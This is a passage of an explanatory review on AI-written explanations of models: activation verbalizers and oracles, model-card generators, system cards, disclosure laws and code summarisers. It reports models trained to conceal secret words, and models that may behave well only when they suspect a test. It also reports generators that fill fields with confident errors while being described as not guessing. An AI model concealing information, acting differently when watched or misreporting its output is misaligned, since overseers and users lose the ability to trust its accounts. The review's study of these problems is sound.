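Lek and colleagues propose an alternative called Flow-NLA. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the text says "horizontal". This rules out half of the options, but the average of right and left is zero, so the text doesn't help the reconstructor make a better single guess. For activations of length 1, the lowest achievable expected error is

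$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the text. Here it is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbalizer gets no reward for writing it.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has it remove the noise. For example, if the original activation pointed either right or up and the noisy copy lies about halfway between, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to determine that the original pointed right. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor recovers the activation across a range of noise levels.

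Compared with the reruns of the original method, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma, and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus, another open model. Classification accuracy changed by less than one point. Most claims are still unsupported, however. The new reward doesn't compare the text with the source either, and Lek and colleagues accept that it may still favour unsupported wording.

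*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the source passage to train a system, AVPO, that tries to rebuild that passage from an activation. AVPO writes eight versions, scores them on how well they preserve the gist, the details, and the names and numbers, and trains on pairs of better and worse versions. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt passage. Readers can inspect this passage, which makes it easier to see where a wrong answer came from.

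For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version scored 0.625 on gist questions, compared with 0.454 for the strongest competing method. On details, it scored 0.623 compared with 0.531. Two reasons for caution are that the model that supplied the training rewards for gist and detail also graded the final answers, and that the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 1.5% to 36.6% over four rounds of training.

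AVPO also has a narrower aim. Someone auditing a model normally has the passage already and wants to know how the model processed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count copying the input as a possible failure of an NLA, because it would allow a good reconstruction without revealing anything new.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model by adding a training objective that keeps chosen content easy to read from the model's activations. A simple classifier can then check the verbalizer's claims about that content. In a small language model, the classifier separated true claims from false ones well, but the verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly less than half the time. The method also requires developers to decide in advance what they will want to check.

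### Training on known answers

NLAs are trained without labels for what activations mean. An *activation oracle*, a language model that receives activations from a target model and answers questions about them, is instead trained on questions with known answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a mixture of question answering, classification and predicting the surrounding text. In their example, researchers had trained the target to play the word game Taboo by giving hints about the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the goal of the game.

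An oracle lets a researcher ask a specific question, but its answer may be a guess based on that question. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian might answer yes because the question suggests it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

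*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, *text inversion*. An oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case a correct answer reveals nothing about the model that someone couldn't learn by reading the transcript.

Tests with secret words partly answer this objection, because the words never appear in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs, without retraining them, to twelve models trained to conceal a word. The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the word for most of their models by describing how the trained model's activations differed from the original's. But the models do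 give hints, so a clever reader of the text might sometimes guess the word too.

Researchers can also train a model to explain its own computations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing interpretability methods to produce the target answers for training. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to describe which inputs activate a feature, to predict the effect of swapping an activation, and to predict how removing part of the prompt changes the answer.

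On new features, the model's descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to existing labels. Qwen3-8B scored 70 after the same training, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64. Li and colleagues see this as evidence of *privileged access*, a model's ability to explain itself better than another model can.

A more mundane explanation is that a model reads activations more easily when they resemble its own. Two models closely related to the target scored 77, and the larger Llama reached 74 after the researchers trained it to translate the target's activations into its own format. The quality of the answers used for training also limits the method. Many existing feature labels are too broad or omit the feature's effect on the output, and a model trained to imitate them will learn the same faults.

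### Predicting what a model would do

An explanation that gives the real cause of a behaviour should help a reader predict what happens when that cause is absent. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to test this. It looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of numbers the function returns as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one response, so the original names had caused it.

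The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five uses of an NLA, an activation oracle or labelled SAE features.

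None of the tools significantly improved AUROC, the probability that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one. Across different settings for Gemma, the changes ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar with another target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The tools did affect individual predictions. For the code example, the NLA's text mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. But Karvonen and colleagues found that other outputs missed the cause or were misleading, which cancelled out the gains. The NLA's text usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. The text explicitly stated that the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims.

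This helps explain why the same tools do well with secret words. A secret word appears nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out in an explanation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often something in the prompt, and the reader has to work out which of the many things there caused it.

The test also puts these tools at a disadvantage because it includes only behaviours that someone can investigate by editing the prompt. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the same study by one of its authors, argues that the tools are most promising where such edits are impractical. For example, it is hard to write a realistic test in which a model could kill someone, so it is hard to find out by experiment whether the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The post still recommends treating causal claims based on these tools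 as only suggestive evidence.

The CHIVE experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. After training, the models were about as accurate on new cases as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. To test whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own.

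Training the Qwen models to write free-form explanations of their behaviour worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict what the target would do but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

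## Model cards generated from Hugging Face repositories

Model cards are easier to check than descriptions of activations, but the first attempts to generate them got many facts wrong.

### Early attempts

Singh, Lodwal and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Model Insights*, wrote 20 questions that a model card should answer, such as which datasets and hardware the developers used. Annotators answered these questions for 25 language models, using the papers on those models. An expert graded several AI models' answers about five of the 25. ChatGPT-3.5 did best, with 25% of its answers fully correct, 43% partly correct and 32% wrong. Its answers often listed the hardware as three V100 GPUs, regardless of which model the question was about.

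Automatic scoring can miss such errors. When Meta's LLaMA named the wrong test dataset for a translation model, a standard similarity measure still scored its answer 0.795 out of 1.

*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes CardGen, which uses a model's paper and GitHub page to answer 31 questions about it. For each question, a language model picks the sections likely to contain the answer and makes up an answer. CardGen uses the made-up answer only to search for passages with a similar meaning, then writes the real answer from those passages.

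For each of 50 models, human raters compared eight cards, one written by people and seven by different language models. The human cards scored 6.66 for accuracy and 1.92 for completeness, while cards by Claude 3 Opus scored 6.56 and 7.28. These seem to be average ranks from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), because the eight scores on each measure add up to 36, the sum of the numbers 1 to 8. If so, people and Claude 3 Opus wrote the most accurate cards, but the scores don't measure how many errors either made. The gap in completeness is partly due to length, since generated cards typically had more than 4,000 words and the human ones were concise versions by Hugging Face staff.

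GPT-4 also checked whether the retrieved passages supported each statement. When GPT-3.5 wrote the model cards, the passages supported 83% of statements about test results, but only 55% of those about bias, risks and limitations and 49% of those about direct use.

### Choosing 48 well-documented models

Toma and colleagues built two newer systems with Google's Gemini models. MCTidy rearranges an existing card into a standard template, and MCGenie writes a new card from the other files in a repository. The team tested both on the same 48 models.

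The researchers started with 944,178 models on Hugging Face and took the 1,000 most popular, of which 993 had a card. Of those cards, 926 were in English, and 231 of these had at least 1,000 words, not counting code. They then dropped models adapted from other models (leaving 176), kept one model per organisation (leaving 61), and removed unsuitable repositories by hand.

These cards are far from typical. The 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues studied averaged 191 words, and even those of the 100 most downloaded models averaged only 521. Popularity is also associated with good documentation. Among 66,909 models on Hugging Face, Wu and colleagues found that documentation differed between popular and unpopular models more consistently than the other kinds of features they measured.

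The choice of models probably inflates MCGenie's results. The models were well documented, with papers for 26 of the 48, so MCGenie had more to draw on. They are also famous. Toma and colleagues removed the human-written cards before running MCGenie, but Gemini's training data may have included the cards of models like Whisper and BLOOM, just as Claude's seems to have included the "Mary and John" circuit. The effect on MCTidy is less clear, because a long card contains more information that MCTidy could drop but has fewer empty sections for it to fill with guesses.

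### Rearranging existing cards

MCTidy gives Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking the original card and the template, and instructs it to move all of the card's content into the template without adding anything. GPT-4o mini drafted a checklist of each original card's claims, and two authors corrected the checklists. One author then compared each rearranged card with its checklist.

The median card kept 93.8% of its claims intact, and the worst kept 47.9%. Some losses were harmless, such as pointers to other parts of the card, but others would matter to users. For example, the card for one speech generator lost its tips on formatting the input, such as adding a comma to make the voice pause. Misplaced content was rare, affecting 28 sections (1.9%).

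MCTidy also added invented or misread information to 147 of the 1,440 sections (10.2%). These errors were most common in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, each of which contained them in 15 of the 48 cards (31.2%).

Much of this material seems to come from the template. Under intended users, MCTidy often added groups that the original card didn't mention, in lists such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". The template's instructions for that section give the same four groups as examples. In 10 cards, the section on ethical considerations repeated the template's instructions word for word. Rewriting the template might therefore remove many of these errors, even with the same model.

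Other additions were guesses about why the developers had chosen a dataset, or references to text "below" that was no longer there. Toma and colleagues consider most of the additions vague and rarely false. But the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat included broad claims about safety practices that the original didn't document, and those could mislead someone deciding whether to use the model.

Toma and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on the few types of section where errors are most common. This would save time but miss many faulty sections. The two worst types account for only 30 of the 147 faulty sections, and the worst seven account for 68, or 46%.

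### Writing new cards

MCGenie gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the repository's files, except the model's weights and other large binary files, along with any associated paper. Gemini has to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" for any section the files don't cover. When a repository was too large, the researchers summarised or removed bulky files such as vocabulary lists.

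A jury of language models then checked each section against the files. It found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had an average of 1.41 wrong sections, or 31 in total. With 32 sections per card (the counts in the paper vary from 30 to 34), the error rate is

$$\frac{31}{48\times 32}\approx 2.0\%.$$

So only about 2% of sections were wrong, yet 46% of cards contained an error. This is roughly what one would expect if the errors were scattered at random, since the probability of at least one error among 32 sections is

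$$1-(1-0.02)^{32}\approx 0.48.$$

The 2% figure is more relevant to someone looking up a single fact than to someone about to publish the whole card, who needs the 46% figure. The 2% also slightly understates the error rate because it counts blank sections as correct. MCGenie left 530 sections blank, and if none of the errors were in those, about 3% of the filled sections were wrong.

In about 60% of the errors, the card didn't match the source it cited, for instance on the size of a dataset or the learning rate. Readers could easily miss these errors because a citation makes a claim look checked.

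Another 23% or so were unsupported inferences. For example, MCGenie inferred the language that llama-2-ko-7b specialises in from the model's name. "Ko" is the standard abbreviation for Korean, so the inference is probably right, but the card contained no other evidence for it. In the remaining 17%, the jury couldn't find the cited file or couldn't verify the claim from it. The researchers had caused two of these cases by removing or shortening files before the jury saw them.

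Some errors arise because the sources conflict. Whisper large-v3, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, first converts sound into a chart of each frequency band's strength over time. MCGenie's card lists 80 bands, or channels, and cites the Whisper paper, but the configuration file lists 128. The paper describes earlier versions of Whisper, so the configuration file is right for this one. A developer who followed the card would prepare the audio incorrectly.

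The card for the language model BLOOM correctly gives the vocabulary size as 250,880, which matches the configuration file, but it also wrongly cites the paper, which gives 250,680. A generator could handle both cases by comparing its sources and listing any disagreements for a person to resolve.

### What the jury could miss

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged every section, and GPT-5 decided when they disagreed. Gemini was therefore grading its own cards. If it missed one of its own mistakes, the section counted as wrong only if both Claude and GPT-5 marked it wrong. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to accept their own mistakes, so such misses could be common.

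The jurors also saw only the files that each card cited, because some repositories exceeded the jurors' input limits. They therefore couldn't detect when a card contradicted an uncited file or left out a warning from one.

Toma and colleagues sorted the reported errors by type but didn't verify them, because that would have required domain expertise and a lot of searching through files. Some of the reports are probably false alarms. When a similar jury looked for misplaced content in MCTidy's cards, two of the authors checked its reports and rejected 10 of 38.

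Missed errors are a bigger concern, because nobody checked the sections that the jury passed. If the jury missed as many errors as it found, 4% of sections would be wrong, and about 73% of cards would contain at least one error if the errors were spread randomly. Checking a random sample of 150 passed sections by hand would be a good start. If the sample contained no errors, the rate of missed errors would probably be below 2%.

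MCTidy's results are another reason to doubt that MCGenie introduced errors into only 2% of sections. MCTidy introduced errors into 10%, even though moving text into a template seems easier than writing a card from scratch. MCGenie used a newer model, which may explain some of the difference. But MCTidy's cards also faced a much stricter test, because a person checked them claim by claim and counted anything extra as an error. Running MCGenie's jury on MCTidy's cards would show how many of the 147 faulty sections the jury can find.

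### What does a similarity of 0.9 mean?

Toma and colleagues also report that MCGenie's cards have an average similarity of 0.9 to the human-written ones. They used a language model to turn each card into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and then compared the vectors. A score of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

Another of their experiments shows that a similarity score of 0.9 is weak evidence that two cards have the same content. They regenerated the cards for the 26 models that had a paper, without giving MCGenie the paper. About two-thirds of the sections came out blank, but the median similarity to the earlier versions was still 0.91. So a card can lose much of its content and remain about as similar to the full version as MCGenie's cards are to the human ones. A single error, such as changing 128 channels to 80, affects the score even less because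 it barely alters the overall meaning of a long document.

Toma and colleagues' advice on which files to use has the same problem. Leaving out the configuration files changed the cards little (a similarity of 0.95), and they conclude that these files are much less important than the paper. But in the Whisper example, the configuration file had the right number and the paper didn't. Leaving out configuration files to save money could remove the best source for technical settings while barely changing the similarity score.

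### Blank sections

Counting blank sections is more informative. This table gives the share of cards in which a section was blank:

| Section | Human cards | MCGenie | MCGenie without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing of training data | 42% | 15% | 15% |
| Preprocessing of evaluation data | 75% | 42% | 88% |
| Hardware needed to load the model | 63% | 38% | 50% |
| Training datasets | 6% | 35% | 65% |
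| How to use the model | 0% | 19% | 42% |
| Licence | 29% | 52% | 73% |
| Ethical considerations | 27% | 31% | 69% |
| Recommendations | 6% | 23% | 77% |
| All 32 sections | 33% | 35% | 68% |

(The first two columns cover all 48 models, and the last covers the 26 with a paper.)

MCGenie's cards were about as complete as the human-written ones overall. They were more complete on technical details that people often leave out, but less complete on the licence and how to use the model, possibly because developers had recorded this information only in the cards that the researchers removed.

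A filled section can still leave out what a reader wants to know. Removing the paper made no difference to how often MCGenie described the preprocessing of training data, but removing the files for the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, raised the share of preprocessing sections left blank from 15% to 35%. In many of the filled sections, MCGenie was probably describing how the model splits text. The template allows this, but such a description doesn't show whether the developers removed duplicates or filtered out harmful material.

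The gap in usage instructions matters because many people consult a model card to learn how to use the model. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer collected 11,278 discussions containing Hugging Face users' questions about models. A card that followed the standard template would have answered 42.5% of the questions they analysed. It wouldn't have answered common questions about usage and hardware, so the researchers added sections on both to the template that MCGenie fills in.

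Without the paper, MCGenie left the citation and the reasons for choosing the training data blank in all 26 cards. The table probably understates the paper's importance, because the middle column includes 22 models that never had a paper. The result is partly reassuring, because with less information MCGenie mostly left sections blank, as instructed, instead of making something up. But the researchers measured only similarity and blanks, so the accuracy of the third of sections it did fill in is unknown.

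MCGenie's results without a paper also better indicate how it would perform on the models that most need a card. Liang and colleagues note that even many popular repositories have no paper. A generator that has only the code, as in NVIDIA's test with the documentation removed, has even less information to use.

### How good are human-written cards?

The 48 human cards in the table are much better than average. Of all the cards Liang and colleagues studied, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Just 2% covered environmental impact, and software had written most of those sections. In 542 of the 639, the text matched the templates of two model-building tools that also fill in part of the card.

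In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) studied the cards of the 500 most downloaded models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked each card for 39 items. About 68% of the cards gave no information about the training data, and 96% gave none about bias, risks and limitations. For 23% of the models, the annotators couldn't tell which output label meant which sentiment, so a user would have to find out by trial and error whether "Label0" means positive or negative.

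Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88% of model authors overstated their model's performance. This claim goes beyond their evidence. Around 60% of the models had no reported score, so the 88% applies to at most 200 of the 500. Almost none of the authors said what test data they had used, so Kadasi and colleagues retested the models on three standard datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news. Most models scored lower than the scores on their cards, but a model usually does worse on unfamiliar text, even if its author reported the original score honestly.

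Users still have reason to be cautious about the scores in model cards. On 1,000 Reddit comments, the models' F1 scores averaged 0.41, compared with 0.74 in the cards. Some of that gap may be because the comments were hard to classify, since the human annotators often disagreed about them too.

AI-written cards can inherit this problem. If a paper reports a score that holds only for one narrow dataset, a generator that copies it accurately will produce a misleading card, and a jury that compares the card with the paper will pass it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overstated claims in the source papers could end up in CardGen's cards.

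These studies can't show whether people or language models make more errors. Liang and colleagues measured what human-written cards contain, Kadasi and colleagues retested one kind of number, and Toma and colleagues used human-written cards as the reference. Giving the 48 original cards to MCGenie's jury would allow a fairer comparison. If the jury also found errors in about half of them, MCGenie's 46% would look much less worrying.

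### Models as reviewers of system cards

Leading AI companies publish much longer documents, called system cards, with their new models. Anthropic has used its own models to review its system cards. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, the company gave a near-final draft of the card's alignment section to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, and published its review in the card. The review confirmed that the section disclosed the concerns that had received the most attention inside the company, but also noted that the assessment was "assembled under real time pressure".

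Two of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, one for Claude Sonnet 5 and one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment". These sections document Claude's role in reviewing the cards, but they aren't evidence that Claude drafted them.

A reviewer with access to internal discussions can look for omissions, which MCGenie's jury couldn't do when the missing information was in an uncited file. But outsiders can't repeat that check, and the company that wrote the card also trained the reviewer.

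System cards contain errors. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its summary had wrongly given the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". The card had also described a grading change that had not yet been applied in the runs that produced the published scores. Anthropic also corrected the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which had misattributed a quote from Claude Opus 4.6. It isn't clear whether people or models wrote these passages. An automated check should be able to find the mismatch in risk levels, since both appeared in the same document.

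## NVIDIA's model card generator with the documentation removed

MCGenie mostly left sections blank when it had no paper to read, but nobody measured the accuracy of the sections it did fill in. NVIDIA measured this for its own generator, the MCG toolkit, after removing far more than the paper. It reported the results in a post promoting the toolkit, but they are still informative, partly because some are unflattering.

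### From repository to model card

The toolkit takes a link to a repository or web page, or an uploaded file, and produces a card in three stages.

*Ingestion* fetches the material, cuts it into chunks and sorts these into documentation, configuration files and code.

*Extraction* finds the information for each field of the card. A small model turns the chunks into vectors so that the toolkit can search them by meaning, and a second model ranks the results by relevance. The toolkit searches documentation, configuration files and code separately so that it can favour the more informative sources. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then reads the best passages and writes an answer, following a template and a style guide for that field. The toolkit checks each answer before accepting it, though NVIDIA doesn't say what it checks for. The same material goes into four other cards, on bias,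 explainability, privacy, and safety and security.

*Rendering* turns the answers into a readable document, which the user can edit before downloading it.

Most factual errors probably arise during extraction. If the search misses the right passage, GPT-OSS-120B can get a field wrong even if it reads the retrieved text correctly. For Whisper large-v3, the number of frequency bands would be wrong if the search returned the paper but not the configuration file.

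Users can also replace the models, the template and the style guides. Oracle, one of the first companies to adopt the toolkit, uses a smaller NVIDIA model for extraction. An error rate measured with one model may not hold for another, so each company would need to repeat the test on its own setup.

### With the documentation in place

NVIDIA ran the toolkit on public repositories and scored each field against the source documentation. The completion rate is the share of all fields with meaningful content, and accuracy is the share of filled fields that are correct. These are the results for the main card:

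| Target model | Time | Fields filled | Filled fields correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 56 s | 97% | 92% |
| Cosmos Reason 2 | 86 s | 94% | 82% |
| Parakeet | 65 s | 92% | 87% |
| Proteina | 52 s | 94% | 82% |
| Models from other developers, average | about 80 s | about 89% | about 80% |

The first four are NVIDIA's own models. The last row covers DeepSeek-V3, Evo2, Gemma and Llama.

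NVIDIA reports that the generator filled 91% of fields overall and that 76% of those were correct. The 76% can't be an average of the rows in the table, because every accuracy there is higher. It may include the four additional cards, where topics like bias leave more room for error, but NVIDIA doesn't explain the difference. NVIDIA also says that most repositories took under a minute, but only two of the five in the table did.

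If the 76% figure is right, a card with 30 fields would have about 27 filled, and six or seven of those would be wrong. That error rate is much higher than MCGenie's, whose jury found errors in 2–3% of sections. But MCGenie used a different model and its jury could easily have missed errors, so the two figures don't show which generator is better.

Because NVIDIA scored against the documentation, a correct answer taken from a more up-to-date configuration file would count as an error.

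### With the documentation removed

NVIDIA then deleted all the .pdf, .md and .txt files from the repositories and ran the toolkit again. Across five models, it filled an average of 61% of the fields, and "strict accuracy" was 28%.

The code still included comments, where programmers often explain their work, so this is not quite a test on code alone. Removing .txt files also probably cost the toolkit some technical information that a real undocumented repository would contain, since many Python projects list the software they need in a file called requirements.txt.

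As with MCGenie, the test may have been easier because the models being documented are well known. GPT-OSS-120B's training data could have included facts about Llama or DeepSeek-V3, but it would not include facts about a company's unreleased model.

The drop from 76% to 28% looks like a direct comparison, but the two figures have different denominators. The 76% is a share of filled fields. The 28% is a share of "verifiable" fields, which may or may not include fields that the toolkit left blank. Suppose that a card has 100 fields and that all of them can be verified. If the 28% applies to all 100, then 28 are right. If it applies only to the 61 filled fields, then 17 are right:

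| Per 100 fields | With documentation | Without it, if 28% is of all fields | Without it, if 28% is of filled fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled and right | 69 | 28 | 17 |
| Filled but not right | 22 | 33 | 44 |
| Blank | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Share of filled fields that are right | 76% | 46% | 28% |

Between 33 and 44 fields are therefore filled but not right. With the same denominator as the original 76%, accuracy fell to between 28% and 46%, so more than half of what the toolkit wrote without documentation was not right. The number of such fields rose even though the toolkit filled 30 fewer fields overall.

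NVIDIA's post mentions that the denominators differ, but the AI-generated summary at the top of the page omits this. The summary puts the 76% and the 28% side by side as "accuracy" and attributes the 76% to models from other developers, whereas the post gives that figure for the whole test set. A reader who stops at the summary gets a misleading account of the tool. The page does warn that AI-generated content may be incomplete and that readers should verify important information.

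### Does the toolkit guess?

When the toolkit can't fill a field confidently, it marks the field as "not found" or "information not available". NVIDIA says the toolkit "doesn't compensate by guessing" and that these markings make it a useful "gap-finder" for teams still writing their documentation.

The results partly support this. Without documentation, the toolkit left 39 fields blank instead of 9, so it did respond to the missing information. But if every field has a correct answer, the toolkit failed to give that answer for 72 to 83 fields and left only 39 of them blank, missing about half of the gaps.

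The remaining 33 to 44 fields are filled in incorrectly. By NVIDIA's description, the toolkit leaves a field blank when its confidence is too low, so these answers must have passed whatever test it applies. Whether or not they count as guesses, someone reading the card sees a filled field with no warning, and a team that relied on the blanks to find its gaps would overlook these errors.

"Strict" accuracy could understate how well the toolkit does, because it may count partly correct answers as wrong. Such answers can be common, as they were in Singh and colleagues' test of ChatGPT.

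The other is that many fields may not be verifiable. Suppose only 60 of the 100 fields are verifiable, and the toolkit fills 21 of them and all 40 of the others. If the 28% applies to all 60 verifiable fields, 17 of the 21 are right and only four are known to be wrong. This is an extreme case, but NVIDIA's figures don't exclude it. Even so, it would do little to support the claim about guessing, because the card would contain 40 statements that nobody could verify.

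NVIDIA could settle the question by publishing the results field by field for the five repositories. For each field, a reader would need to know:

- what the toolkit wrote, or that it left the field blank;
- the reference answer, if there is one;
- whether the remaining files contained that answer;
- whether the scorer judged the toolkit's answer right, partly right, wrong or impossible to verify.

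The third item matters most. When the remaining files don't contain the answer, the toolkit should write "not found", and the share of such fields that it fills anyway would directly measure how often it guesses. When the files do contain the answer and the toolkit gets it wrong, the problem is in searching or reading, and a better model might fix it. NVIDIA attributes the fall in accuracy to the missing documentation, but an overall figure of 28% doesn't show how many errors were of each kind.

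### What the law requires

NVIDIA presents the toolkit partly as a response to regulation, and names California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act.

AB 2013 added a section on training data to California's Civil Code. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the developer of a generative AI system must post documentation about the training data on its website before making the system publicly available to Californians. The requirement covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022 and applies again to each substantial modification, so a company that frequently updates its models has a good reason to automate the documentation.

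The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets that addresses twelve listed topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists several of them:

- whether the data is under copyright, bought, licensed or in the public domain;
- whether it includes personal information;
- how the developer cleaned or modified it, and for what purpose;
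- whether the developer used synthetic data;
- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it.

Code is a poor source for much of this. A script may show that the developers removed duplicates, but it seldom shows why, and it is unlikely to record whether they had a licence for the text. A generator with only the code would have to leave such fields blank or infer the answers. NVIDIA suggests that users can update the template when a new disclosure rule appears. This would add the right headings, but not the missing information. NVIDIA also doesn't report accuracy by field, so its test can't show how well the toolkit would handle the topics in AB 2013.

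Outsiders would struggle to find errors in these summaries. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether a model learned from one of their drawings. The summary may name a source and a collection period, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. If a generator named the wrong source, the illustrator would have no obvious way to tell.

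The law is in force. The AI company xAI argued that it violates free speech, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continues, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI took its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

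Neither law requires a company to document an AI system merely for supplying a documentation tool. AB 2013 requires "the developer" to post the documentation. Judging by that wording, a company that publishes a generated summary most likely has to answer for its errors, whichever tool wrote it. The wording doesn't settle what the company would owe for an honest mistake, or whether it could recover any of that from the tool's supplier. Recovery would probably depend on their contract.

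The law firm Perkins Coie notes that AB 2013's definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, so the developer may not be the company that originally trained the model. The law refers to data "used by the developer", so such a company might have to document only the data it added. If it must also document the original training data, it may have little more than the repository to work from, and NVIDIA's test suggests that a card generated that way would be unreliable.

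## AI summaries of training code

NVIDIA's toolkit did badly without documentation partly because a model card includes information that isn't in the code, such as the intended uses. A summary of training code only has to describe what the code does, so it should be easier to get right. The main difficulty is that the settings for one run can be spread across several files, and one file can override another.

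### How a model summarises a repository

A large repository doesn't fit into one prompt, so documentation tools split it up, summarise the parts and merge the summaries. *CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that works this way.

CodeWiki first runs a parser, an ordinary program that lists the functions and classes and records which ones depend on which. It then groups them into modules, starting from entry points such as the main program. For this step it uses their identifiers instead of their code, so that it can handle very large repositories. An AI agent then reads each module's code and writes a page about it, passing parts to other agents if the module is too complex. A language model uses these pages to write pages for the larger modules, working up to an overview of the whole repository.

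For a training pipeline, the parts might be data preparation, the network, the training loop and the launch script. The model that writes the overview works from the pages on these parts, so it can't easily restore a detail missing from one of those pages.

### Where errors enter

Some errors come from files that the tool never reads. CodeWiki supports seven programming languages, but not shell or YAML, and many training runs start from a shell script and take their settings from a YAML file. A tool like this could describe the training loop accurately and still miss the settings used in the run. Even a tool that reads the configuration file can go wrong, because the launch command often overrides the file's defaults.

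Dead code, which never runs, can also mislead. If a repository contains a function that removes duplicate documents but nothing calls it, a summary of that function alone suggests that the pipeline removes duplicates. Names can mislead too, because a function named `filter_toxic_text` might only count toxic passages. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of names by changing them without changing the program's behaviour, then checking whether a model's answers shift to match the misleading names.

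Comments become outdated when someone changes the code without updating them. *Reversa* (2026) cites an experiment by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed models' understanding of code, but missing documentation didn't necessarily do so. Deleting a doubtful comment may therefore be safer than leaving it in.

Merging can also combine pages that disagree. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to compare pairs of pages about pieces of code that depend on each other. In existing tools, an average of 13% of these pairs contradicted each other.

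### A batch of 512 or 1,024

In this constructed example, a configuration file named `base.yaml` contains two settings:

```
examples_per_device: 8
accumulation_steps: 4
```

The launch script contains one command:

```
launch --devices 16 train.py --config base.yaml --accumulation-steps 8
```

With gradient accumulation, each device processes several groups of examples before the model's weights change, which saves memory. The batch size counts all of these examples, across all the devices:

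$$\text{batch size} = \text{examples per device}\times\text{accumulation steps}\times\text{devices}$$

Suppose `base.yaml` sets 8 examples per device and 4 accumulation steps, but the launch script runs on 16 devices and raises the accumulation steps to 8. One agent summarises `base.yaml` correctly. A second agent writes that the launch script "starts training on 16 devices with the settings in base.yaml", which leaves out the override. The model that merges the two summaries then calculates a batch size of 8 × 4 × 16 = 512, although the run used 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024.

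Every number in the calculation appears in the repository, and the arithmetic is right. Someone who repeated the run from this summary would use half as many examples for each weight update, and so make twice as many updates per pass over the data. If their model turned out differently, they would have no obvious reason to suspect the batch size.

### Error rates in ordinary software

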